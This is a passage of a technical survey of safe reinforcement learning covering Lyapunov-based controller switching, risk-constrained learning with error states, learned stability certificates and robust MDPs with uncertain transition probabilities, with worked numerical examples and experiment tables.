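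Each learner used Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but computes its target from the action the learner takes next instead of the best one. The learner picked a controller every second, choosing at random one time in ten. Perkins and Barto ran each learner 25 times, with 20,000 learning trials per run and a test without exploration after each trial. A trial ended in failure after 900 seconds.

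| | Energy always rises | Energy-raising controllers and constant torques | Constant torques only | Least informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten tests that reached the goal | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Mean time, first ten tests | 25.4 s | 70.7 s | 222 s | 584 s |
| Longest test | 35.2 s | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| Mean time, last 1,000 tests | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 19.5 s | 18.7 s |
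| Mean time, last 1,000 learning trials | 21.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.4 s | 22.3 s |

The gap between 100 and 50.4 per cent overstates the effect of guaranteed descent, because the least informed learner also had to reach a much smaller target. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, because those learners differed only in whether they could also choose constant torques. Adding these torques made some tests fail, even though the safe controllers were still available. A learner that keeps choosing the same constant torque can keep the pendulum in a cycle that never reaches an energy of 2.

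Exploration made this second learner safer because random choices sometimes pick an energy-raising controller, so Theorem 2 applies during learning. No learning trial lasted longer than 80.9 seconds. The tests had no exploration, so they had no guarantee. Perkins and Barto set $q$ to the rate of random choice, 0.1. Only two of the four controllers are certain to raise the energy, so $q$ should be 0.05, but the theorem still holds.

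In the final tests, the guarantee added 2.3 seconds, or about 12 per cent. Energy rises slowly when the pendulum is moving slowly, so it helps to push against the motion near the end of a swing and turn the pendulum around quickly. The safe learner could not do this, because doing so would briefly lower the energy. It still beat the strong controller alone, which took 24.8 seconds. While the learners were still exploring, the safe one was faster, taking 21.2 seconds against 22.3 for the least informed. At least on this task, the guarantee may therefore not slow a system that keeps learning indefinitely.

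Perkins and Barto also treat the energy limit of 2 as a safety constraint, because too much energy could damage equipment or cause dangerously fast motion. The limit held for three of the four learners, because it depends on switching the motor off, not on which controllers the learner can choose. In the simulation, the energy usually overshot by about 0.0001 because time advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds, so they added a small corrective torque.

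Another experiment shows that a guarantee with probability one can mean little in practice. Perkins and Barto added random disturbances to the pendulum's position. The learner's task was to keep the pendulum in a zone within about 29 degrees of upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. The disturbances alone will push the pendulum into this zone infinitely often, with probability one, under any controller. A learner with Lyapunov-based controllers and one with constant torques therefore had the same formal guarantee. But in the first test, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds outside the zone with the Lyapunov-based controllers and 922 seconds with the constant torques. By the end of learning, the figures were 193 and 203, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

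### The robot arm

The other test system was a simulated arm with three joints, which had to reach out horizontally and stop. Each trial was penalized according to the arm's distance from this position and the torque used. A standard controller cancels most of the arm's natural dynamics and treats what remains as a linear system. It always brings the arm to the goal and has a quadratic Lyapunov function, but it wastes effort. For instance, folding the arm first makes it easier to swing, but a controller that folds the arm does not bring it to the goal and may increase the Lyapunov function.

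Perkins and Barto found a way to make any such controller safe. The arm follows the controller as long as this lowers the Lyapunov function at a rate of at least 0.1, and otherwise switches to the standard controller. It also switches when the function's value falls below 0.1, close to the goal. The designer therefore needs only one controller that always lowers the function, and can experiment freely with the others.

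The table compares learners with and without this safeguard on the deterministic arm. Each of the 25 runs had 1,000 rounds of tests from nine starting positions.

| | With safeguard | Without safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test cost, first ten rounds | 445 | 2,219 |
| Worst single test | 2,412 | 244,510 |
| Mean test cost, last 100 rounds | 320 | 284 |
| Mean cost while exploring, last 100 rounds | 353 | 442 |

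The safeguard raised the final mean cost by about 13 per cent and reduced the worst cost by a factor of about 100. As with the pendulum, the safe learner did better while both learners were still exploring. Its final cost was still about a quarter lower than the standard controller's 434. Random disturbances to the joints hardly changed these results, and the worst test cost was 2,488 with the safeguard and 244,580 without it.

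### Known dynamics and hand-made functions

The method requires a Lyapunov function, and no general procedure finds one for every nonlinear system. Perkins and colleagues reply that engineers already know suitable functions for many practical problems. The method also mainly suits tasks with a target state. It fits the two-speed machine less well, because the operator wants to maximize output over time rather than reach a particular state.

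In the experiments, the designers also knew the dynamics. Perkins and Barto concede that online learning is then "not strictly necessary", because the learner can practise in a simulator. This weakens the case for safety during learning, but the guarantee also covers the final learned policy. That matters when the states are continuous, because testing cannot cover every state. The learners without a guarantee also sometimes failed in tests.

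If the model is wrong, the proof may fail. The pendulum model has no friction, for example. With a friction torque of $b\dot\theta$ opposing the motion, the energy changes at a rate of

$$\dot E=\dot\theta\,u-b\,\dot\theta^2.$$

This is negative whenever the pendulum moves faster than $|u|/b$, even if the motor pushes in the direction of motion. A controller meant to raise the energy might then lower it over one second.

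Perkins and Barto suggested finding one function that works as a Lyapunov function for a class of systems when the dynamics are partly unknown. They conjectured that a learner could then adapt safely to whichever of those systems it faced. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, had already combined learning with control methods for uncertain systems, though for a narrower range of systems and learners.

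### Lyapunov functions for constrained MDPs

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the earlier Lyapunov methods for relying on hand-crafted functions. They constructed the function automatically for constrained MDPs, starting from a baseline policy that already meets the cost limit. In their method, $L(s)$ is an allowance for the expected cost from state $s$ onwards. It is never negative, it is zero once the run has ended, and its value at the start is at most the limit $d$. A new policy $\pi$ is acceptable if, in every state,

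$$c(s)+\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,L(s')\le L(s).$$

The cost of the current step plus the expected allowance afterwards must therefore be no more than the current allowance. On average, $L$ falls at each step by at least the cost incurred. $L$ starts at no more than $d$ and cannot go below zero, so the total expected cost is at most $d$. Checking each state separately enforces a limit on the whole run, which the ordinary Bellman equation cannot do.

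To build $L$, Chow and colleagues add the unused part of the limit to the baseline policy's expected future cost. In the simplest version, they spread the unused part evenly over the expected length of the run. If the limit is 5, the baseline policy has an expected cost of 1, and a run lasts 40 steps on average, the spare 4 units come to 0.1 per step. In each state, the new policy can then use any action probabilities that raise the expected next allowance by at most 0.1 compared with the baseline. The new policy becomes the next baseline, and the process repeats.

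If the model is known, every policy in this sequence meets the limit, and none performs worse than the one before. The sequence may not reach the best policy. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable $L$ leads to the optimum if the baseline is close enough to it, but checking this condition requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from the unknown optimum.

The experiments used a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where a vehicle had to reach a destination while crossing obstacles at most five times on average. When the model was known, policy iteration with the Lyapunov constraint stayed within the limit and performed well at every density of obstacles. Lagrange multipliers gave nearly optimal results in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. The versions that learned without a model used neural networks to estimate costs and started from a random baseline.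 Once they had found a safe policy, all later policies in these experiments stayed safe, but the proof of safety covers only exact values, not estimates.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to continuous actions, such as a steering angle. In a later version, Chow and colleagues say they aim to keep policies "near-safe" during training and at convergence.

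### Learned certificates

Current methods can also learn the Lyapunov function itself. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised training a neural network as a Lyapunov function alongside a controller. Their 2019 method adds a program that searches for states where the function does not decrease. Training continues on these counterexamples until the search finds none. The search has to cover the whole region because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out, a network trains on a finite number of samples, while stability must also hold at every point between them.

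Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) apply this approach to a pendulum in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They train a small network to imitate a standard linear controller, then train a second network as its Lyapunov function, and finally train both together. To verify the result, they divide a region of angles and speeds into cells and compute an upper bound on the change in the Lyapunov function within each cell. If every bound is negative, the function falls throughout the region. The largest set of the form $L(s)\le c$ that fits in the region is then safe to start from, because the pendulum cannot leave it. With their best type of network, training and verification took about four minutes on average on a desktop computer and succeeded in all five runs.

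This pendulum is much easier to control than Perkins and Barto's because its motor can exert about eight times gravity's maximum torque, enough to lift the pendulum directly. The proof applies to a known model with 0.05-second time steps. It excludes a small area around the upright position, where the function falls too slowly to check reliably, so it can show that the pendulum comes close to upright but not that it converges to it. Both test systems have only two state variables. On the other system, a vehicle following a circular path, a quadratic function eventually certified a larger region than any of the neural networks.

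In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these approximations. Their networks divide the state space into regions where the Lyapunov function is linear, and they check each region against the exact equations of motion. In one example, a first attempt with eight neurons produced 16 regions, ten of which contained violations that the program could use for further training. They also prove that verifying such functions is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no method can quickly rule out violations in every case unless P equals NP, so systems with many variables remain difficult.

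Lyapunov functions no longer always have to be found by hand. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate, which marks a boundary that the system cannot cross into an unsafe region. Automatic solvers then check the required inequalities, and a model tries to prove any that remain in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 test systems. Solvers alone left 22 of those 81 unresolved. In one case, a solver ran out of time on an inequality containing a cosine, and the model found a valid Lean proof on its third attempt. These proofs do not need to leave out an area around the target. The test set includes 25 systems with five or more state variables.

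All of these certificates assume known dynamics. For unknown systems, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes an extension by Zhou and colleagues that learns a model and allows for its error. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and the Lyapunov function changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If the function falls by more than $K\varepsilon$ at each step in the model, it must also fall in the real system. The designer cannot establish $\varepsilon$ from data alone for states that nobody has visited, and so must also assume a limit on how sharply the real dynamics can change between measurements.

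## 2001 to 2005: a limit on the probability of reaching an error state

Perkins and Barto's guarantees depend on a Lyapunov function and usually on known dynamics. Peter Geibel proposed a method that needs neither. The designer marks dangerous or forbidden states in advance as error states and sets the highest acceptable probability of entering one. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) called the error states "fatal states" and defined a policy's risk as the probability of entering one. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005), submitted in December 2004, gave a fuller account with experiments.

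Most earlier work on risk looked at the variance or the worst outcomes of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. Measuring variance would not have exposed the danger in their grid experiment, because the return varied no more under a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible than under one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

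### A probability written as a cost

Let $\Phi$ be the set of error states. A run ends when it enters one, and it may also end harmlessly elsewhere, for example at a goal. The risk of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\big).$$

To make this an expected cost, Geibel and Wysotzki add a final state that every run enters after it ends. The move from an error state to the final state has a cost of 1, and every other move has a cost of 0. A run can make the costly move only once, so, as in Derman's 1963 replacement problem, the expected total cost equals the probability of an error. With $e_t$ as the cost at step $t$,

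$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} e_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

A limit on the probability of an error is then an ordinary constraint on expected cost, and a learner can estimate the risk the same way it estimates the return.

The sum has no discount factor, which matters for tasks that never end. Over a ten-step job that starts cool, always running the two-speed machine fast has a risk of about 17 per cent. Over an endless run, any policy that uses the same rule at every step has a risk of 1 if it keeps running a hot machine fast, however rarely. Every limit below 1 then allows only the careful policy.

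Planning researchers had already set thresholds on the complementary probability of success. Buridan, the planner Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994) presented in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, searches for plans whose probability of reaching a goal exceeds a given threshold. Blythe (1999), in *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of moving china to a new flat. Driving the china there without packing it succeeds with probability 0.7, and packing it first raises this to 0.95. If the threshold is 0.9, Buridan rejects the first plan and accepts the second.

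Fulkerson, Littman and Keim added cost to this problem in *Speeding Safely*, a short conference paper of the late 1990s. According to Geibel and Wysotzki, the paper defined safety as the probability of reaching a goal and discussed how to find the lowest-cost plan that is safe enough. It adjusted the balance between safety and cost by scaling the cost of each step. If every run ends at a goal or in an error state, safety is 1 minus risk. But a robot that gets stuck in a harmless corner reaches neither, so getting stuck lowers safety without raising risk.

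### What a penalty conceals

A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the system enters an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know how large the remaining risk is. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the learned policy has an expected return of 8. The policy might earn 10 before penalties with a 2 per cent risk of error, or 9 with a 1 per cent risk. The designer can't tell which from the return alone and would have to count errors to find out.

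Geibel and Wysotzki keep return and risk separate. They look for a policy with a high expected return whose risk is at most a chosen limit $\omega$, either from one starting state or from every state of interest. The best policy for this problem may randomise and change with time, but they consider only deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, for efficiency and to keep the controller predictable.

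### Raising the weight on reward

The learner keeps two tables, $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return and $\bar Q(s,a)$ for the risk, and ranks actions by

$$Q_\xi(s,a) = \xi\,Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a),$$

where the weight $\xi$ is zero or positive. Suppose the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and error cost $e$, and lands in $s'$. It finds the action $a^*$ with the highest $Q_\xi$ in $s'$, choosing the one with the higher $Q$ if there is a tie, and updates both tables:

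$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\big),\\
\bar Q(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(e + \bar Q(s',a^*)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Both updates must use the same $a^*$. If each table used its own best action, one would describe the most rewarding policy and the other the safest, and there might be no policy that is both.

Learning starts with $\xi = 0$, so the learner looks for the policy with the lowest risk and uses reward only to break ties. If even that policy's risk exceeds $\omega$, the limit is probably unachievable. Otherwise the learner raises $\xi$ by a small step, resets the learning rate to 1, and continues from the old estimates until the policy is stable again. It repeats this until the risk in some state of interest exceeds $\omega$, and then keeps the best policy that met the limit.

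Dividing $Q_\xi$ by $\xi$ gives $Q - \bar Q/\xi$, so $1/\xi$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. Borkar's constrained learner can start with a multiplier of zero and raise it, while Geibel's starts with an infinite multiplier and lowers it. The search therefore still penalizes errors, but the designer chooses the limit on their probability and the algorithm finds the size of the penalty.

An invented choice among three actions shows how the search can miss the best permitted policy. The risk limit is 0.10.

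| Action | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.01 |
| B | 7 | 0.09 |
| C | 10 | 0.20 |

Action A has the highest weighted score when $\xi$ is below 0.038, and C has the highest score above that. B never has the highest score, so the search goes from A to C, finds that C exceeds the risk limit, and returns A, even though B is within the limit and has a higher expected reward. A linear program would find a still better policy, which chooses C with probability 0.47 and A otherwise, for an expected reward of about 7.4 and a risk of exactly 0.10. Geibel and Wysotzki call their method a heuristic and acknowledge that its solutions are generally suboptimal.

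### When the estimates settle

For a fixed $\xi$, the estimates converge to those of an optimal weighted policy if reward and risk have the same discount factor and the number of states is finite. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with a reward of $\xi r - e$ per step. Since risk is undiscounted, reward must be undiscounted too, and convergence needs one more condition. It is enough that every policy is certain to end the run eventually, or that at least one policy is and every policy that isn't has an infinite cost.

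If rewards are discounted but risk is not, the learner may oscillate. The best action can depend on how long the run has lasted, as in Feinberg and Shwartz's problems with two discount factors, and a policy that ignores time cannot adjust for this.

Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that the estimates still converge if no run can visit the same state twice, though the resulting policy may be suboptimal. In their preliminary experiments, the learner sometimes oscillated between policies, but those policies were sensible.

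Discounting the risk as well prevents the oscillation but understates the danger, as it does for the two-speed machine. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest learning with the discounted risk while keeping a separate undiscounted estimate to decide when to stop raising $\xi$. They add that giving nearby errors more weight may be more natural for long or endless tasks.

### A grid with two dangerous edges

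The first experiment used a 6 by 6 grid in which the 11 squares along the left and bottom edges were error states. Counting from the bottom left corner, one goal was at (2, 2), next to both edges, and the other was in the top right corner, at (6, 6). A move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1. An error had no explicit penalty, but it ended the run, so no reward could follow. The discount factor was 0.9 for reward and 1 for risk, and the risk limit of 0.13 applied to every non-error state.

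The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46 but broke the limit in two squares, (5, 2) and (2, 5), from which it headed along a dangerous edge towards the nearby goal. The minimum-risk policy met the limit everywhere and had a value of 0.442. It sent the learner to the distant goal even from (3, 3), where the other goal was much closer. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with an intermediate policy, which went to the nearby goal from (3, 3) but turned away from it in (5, 2) and (2, 5). Geibel and Wysotzki report that this policy meets the limit in every state that is not an error state.

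That result relies on the learner's own estimates, which seem slightly too low. If a slip is equally likely in each of the three wrong directions, the equations for this policy give a risk of about 0.146 at (2, 4), and likewise at (4, 2). From (2, 4), the policy takes two steps down the left edge, each with a 7 per cent chance of slipping into an error state. The limit is 0.13, so small errors in the estimates are enough to make an unacceptable policy look acceptable.

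There was also little reward to lose by choosing a safer policy, since even the safest had a value only 4 per cent below the maximum. The grid therefore illustrates how the algorithm works but provides little evidence of its usefulness on harder problems.

### The feed tank

The second task came from chemical engineering. A tank receives a fluctuating inflow and feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances and works best at a steady flow of 0.8. In each of 16 time steps, the controller chooses an outflow between 0.55 and 1.05 and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that outflow and 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for all 16 steps with at least a chosen probability. Leaving this range counts as entering an error state.

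The two aims conflict because the inflow is high early on. If the outflow is always 0.8, the average level peaks at 0.74 after four steps, when the tank is above its upper limit in about 30 per cent of runs. To prevent this, the controller has to let out more than is best for the column.

Li and colleagues had published a solution in 2002 that used nonlinear programming and relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained closed-loop controllers, which observed the time and the tank level at every step, and open-loop controllers, which fixed all 16 outflows in advance, as the solution of Li and colleagues did. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8. For the learned controllers, this is an average over ten learning runs, with 1,000 test runs for each.

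| Controller | Required reliability 80% | Required reliability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, closed-loop | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Learned, open-loop | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop controller reduced the deviation by 38 per cent at 80 per cent reliability and by 59 per cent at 90 per cent. But it could react to the actual level, which a fixed schedule cannot do, so these figures combine the benefits of learning and feedback. The open-loop controller, which is the fairer comparison, was 15 per cent better than the earlier solution at 80 per cent reliability and 29 per cent worse at 90 per cent. It was also harder to train, because the learner had to use the list of past outflows as its state, which had up to 15 dimensions.

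Learning has the advantage of not needing the assumptions of Li and colleagues. In a harder version of the problem, the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within limits, their dynamics were nonlinear, and the inflow concentrations followed a distribution with two peaks. The algorithm found policies with a wide range of risks and values, but the lowest risk it achieved was 0.062, which is too high for an operator who requires 95 per cent reliability. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that the risk would fall if the controller could also observe the inflows or past levels.

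They also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule, which gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, on the simpler tank. It chose an outflow of 0.8 in every state, and changing its risk parameter made no difference. That policy has no deviation in any run, so its return is always zero, the best possible, whether or not the tank overflows. No other policy can therefore score better on a criterion based on the spread or the worst case of this return. The rule might work if the reward included a penalty for overflowing, but the designer would then have to choose the penalty.

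### Learning about errors by making them

Geibel and Wysotzki state that they cannot guarantee performance in advance and can only estimate it after learning. For continuous states such as tank levels, they replace the tables with neural networks, whose training may diverge or produce poor policies. The limit applies to the policy that the algorithm finally selects, and the risk can be higher during learning.

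The learner has to enter error states to find out how likely they are. If a tank controller has a 10 per cent risk of reaching an error state in each run, testing it over 1,000 runs will produce about 100 violations. These are harmless in a simulator, but Geibel and Wysotzki also allow for learning on the real process. That is reasonable for a tank that an operator can drain, but not for a plant that could explode.

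### Ordered criteria

For a fixed $\xi$, Geibel's way of ranking actions came partly from *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998), which deals with objectives that have a fixed order of importance. The paper uses the old story of an ass between two plates of food. If the ass eats from one plate, someone may steal the other, and if it guards both, it starves. A sensible compromise is to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to survive. The paper therefore counts food only up to the amount needed to survive. All policies that reach this amount tie on the first criterion and are then ranked by how many plates are stolen.

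Gabor and colleagues also apply the cut-off to expected future amounts so that a learner can compute this step by step. This approximation can reject acceptable policies. Suppose survival requires an average of 1 unit, and a policy leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 units or one worth 0. Its true average is 1, but after cutting the 2 down to 1, the calculation gives only 0.5. However, any policy that reaches the threshold in the calculation also reaches it in fact. Gabor and colleagues made a mistake in this conversion in the original paper and corrected it in 2004 after Geibel pointed it out.

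They tested ordered criteria on noughts and crosses, where the first criterion was to avoid losing and the second was to finish quickly. The learner avoided losing in 85 to 100 per cent of the reachable endings, depending on the opponent, compared with 73 to 76 per cent for a learner with only the first criterion. However, most of this gain came from better exploration, because the single-criterion learner did about as well once it tried random moves.

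### Running out of fuel

An error can also consist of using up a limited resource. Dolgov and Durfee (2003), in *Approximating Optimal Policies for Agents with Limited Execution Resources*, give the example of a plane that runs out of fuel in mid-air. They limit the probability of exceeding the supply, but linear programming handles limits on expected use. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, a follow-up from 2006, explains that they connect the two through Markov's inequality. For a non-negative amount $C$ and a supply $c$,

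$$\Pr(C \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{c}.$$

To keep this probability below $p$, it is enough to keep the expected use below $pc$. This bound is very cautious because it holds for every distribution. With 100 litres of fuel and a 1 per cent limit, the plane may use only 1 litre on average, which rules out even a flight that always uses 50 litres.

*Approximate Probabilistic Constraints and Risk-Sensitive Optimization Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2004) adds variables to the program to describe the spread of the total as well as its mean. If a flight uses 50 litres of fuel on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a standard inequality based on the variance limits the chance of using 100 litres or more to just below 1 per cent. The extra variables make the program much larger and more complex, so the designer can choose how much detail to include. Unlike Geibel's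 method, both methods need a known model with finitely many states.

When many agents share a resource, the variations in their use partly cancel out. In 2017, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality to this problem in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*. The inequality bounds how far a sum of independent amounts is likely to stray from its mean. If 100 independent agents each use between 0 and 1 unit, and their total use averages 84 units, the probability that the total reaches 100 is at most 0.6 per cent.

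Geibel's 2006 paper replaces Markov's inequality with trial and error. It solves the linear program for many limits on expected cost, estimates each solution's probability of a violation from test runs, and keeps the best policy that is safe enough. The paper compares this method with three others on 20 randomly generated MDPs of up to 50 states. The weighted method did about as well as linear programming. This surprised Geibel because only linear programming can produce randomised policies, but the policies it found very rarely randomised. A version of Gabor and colleagues' method gave acceptable but less stable results. Adding the accumulated cost to the state did worst, because it greatly increased the number of states and the costs had to be rounded. Geibel notes that problems can be constructed in which linear programming does better than the weighted method, as it does in the choice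 among actions A, B and C.

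## 2000 to 2005: policies that hold for a range of possible models

A calculated risk of 2 per cent is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Heger's worst-case criterion guards against unlucky transitions when the designer knows which transitions are possible. But people usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and the estimates may be wrong. Schneider's cautious controller averaged over such errors. Around 2000, several groups began instead to plan for the least favourable model in a set of candidates, called the uncertainty set.

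Suppose a planner can take a sure reward of 7.5 or a gamble that pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The estimated chance of success is 0.8, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.7 to 0.9. A planner that uses the estimate values the gamble at 8 and takes it. A robust planner values it at 7, its expected payoff at the worst probability in the range, and takes the sure reward. Under Heger's criterion, the gamble is worth 0 because it can fail.

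If the true probability is 0.6, the gamble is worth only 6, so the robust value of 7 is no longer a lower bound. This does no harm here because robust planning rejects the gamble anyway. If the sure reward were 6.5, however, robust planning would choose the gamble for its robust value of 7, even though it is worth less than the sure reward.

### Games against an unknown model

Silver (1963) had already studied this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated it as a game against an opponent, conventionally called "nature", that picks the transition probabilities. They adapted policy iteration to two cases, one where nature picks the worst probabilities for the decision-maker and one where it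 picks the best. They also considered a decision-maker who assigns probabilities to the possible models, and used the solutions of the two games as lower and upper bounds in the search for a policy. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, used linear inequalities to describe the possible probabilities. These inequalities can express statistical confidence limits or verbal statements about what is likely.

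Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, used a simpler description, with an upper and lower bound on every transition probability and reward. The 2000 journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm that computes, for any policy, the narrowest range that contains its value in every model within the bounds. Suppose a fast step breaks a hot machine with a probability between 1 and 3 per cent. At $\gamma=0.9$, always running fast from the hot state is then worth between 15.7 and 18.3.

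Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, proved that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of possible models is NP-hard in general, but tractable if the set is convex, meaning that any blend of two models in the set is also in the set. They also used such sets to cover systems that are not quite Markovian. For example, if a machine's chance of breaking depends on how long it has been hot, the modeller can use a range of probabilities that covers every case instead of adding that time to the state.

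### The robust Bellman equation

Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of possible distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big).$$

The algorithm finds the worst distribution in the set for each action, then picks the action with the best worst-case value. Repeating this calculation makes the values converge from any starting guess, as in an ordinary discounted MDP.

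The resulting value is the policy's lowest expected return under any model in the set. If the true model is in the set, the true expected return is at least that high. Individual runs can still go badly, because the guarantee covers only the average. For the two-speed machine, the careful policy becomes optimal only when the highest possible chance of a breakdown exceeds about 4 per cent. With a range of 1 to 3 per cent, the robust policy still runs a hot machine fast until it breaks.

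An engineer can use a similar calculation to check whether a fixed policy meets a cost limit, by finding its highest expected cost across the possible models. Running the machine fast in 44 per cent of hot steps only just meets the limit when the chance of a breakdown is 2 per cent, so this policy fails the check if the chance may be as high as 3 per cent. Finding the best policy that passes is harder. Iyengar (2002) points out in *Robust dynamic programming* that the natural robust version of the linear program for MDPs is not convex, so the standard tool for cost limits does not carry over directly.

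### Why nature chooses separately

The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature picks a distribution separately for each state and action, and that no choice restricts a later one. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity. It matters because a policy's worst-case return is a minimum over the distribution $p$ for the first step and the distributions $\bar P$ for all later steps. Write $r_0$ for the first reward and $G$ for the return from the next step on. If the choices are separate,

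$$\min_{p,\,\bar P}\ \mathbb E_p\big[r_0+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\bar P}[G]\big]=\min_{p}\ \mathbb E_p\Big[r_0+\gamma\,\min_{\bar P}\mathbb E_{\bar P}[G]\Big].$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case value of the next state, so the calculation again needs only one number per state. If nature's choice in one state limited its choices in others, the calculation would have to track all earlier choices.

The drawback is that nature may combine choices that contradict each other. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green, with between 10 and 50 of them blue. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that pays 90 if the ball is red is worth exactly 30, whatever the mixture. But if nature chooses the mixture separately at each stage, it can choose 10 blue balls at the first stage, so the chance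 that the ball is not green is 40/90. It can then choose 50 at the second, so the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is 30/80. No single urn fits both choices, yet multiplying the two chances gives a one in six chance of red and a robust value of only 15.

Separate choice also lets the probabilities change every time the system returns to a state. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may change before a driver returns to the same junction, but less so for a fast data network. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, would have preferred a fixed unknown model, since it is easier to estimate a confidence set for one. They found that version of the game hard to solve over a finite horizon, so they solved the version with changing probabilities as a cautious bound. With discounting, the gap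 between the two versions shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows and is zero over an infinite horizon.

Iyengar reaches a similar result for stationary policies, but adds that they are not optimal against a fixed model. Nilim and El Ghaoui find that stationary policies are enough, which is compatible with Iyengar's claim if they mean enough for the best guarantee and Iyengar means the return under the fixed model. A controller that learns the true probabilities as it goes cannot have a better guarantee, because the least favourable model might be the true one, and no policy earns more than the robust value under that model. Learning can still increase the return under every milder model.

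The two groups worked independently, and their work overlapped. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods for sets based on data, but objects that their 2002 report did not prove that its recursion gives the robust value. Nilim and El Ghaoui supplied proofs in a longer report of January 2004. Their journal article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar's article both appeared in 2005.

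### Choosing the set from data

Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against separate intervals for each probability, which they think represent statistical error poorly and make policies too cautious. Intervals allow many probabilities to be at their worst ends at once, which is much less likely than any one of them being there. They prefer sets based on likelihood or on relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution $p$ is from the observed frequencies $q$:

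$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}\le t.$$

Iyengar sets $t=c/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $c$ comes from the chi-squared distribution. For a hot machine, which can only stay hot or break after a fast step, $c$ is 3.84 at 95 per cent confidence. After 2 breakdowns in 100 fast steps, the set includes breakdown probabilities of up to about 5.3 per cent, and the robust policy is the careful one. After 20 breakdowns in 1,000 steps, the upper end is about 2.9 per cent, and the robust policy runs the machine fast. More data make the policy less cautious, but collecting them in this example involves 20 breakdowns.

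The confidence level in this calculation applies to a single state and action, but the lower bound on the return is guaranteed only if every distribution the policy relies on is in its set. If a policy relies on 100 independent estimates, each with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.6 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each estimate would need about 99.95 per cent. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood method starts from a confidence region for the whole matrix of transitions under an action and derives the sets for individual states from it.

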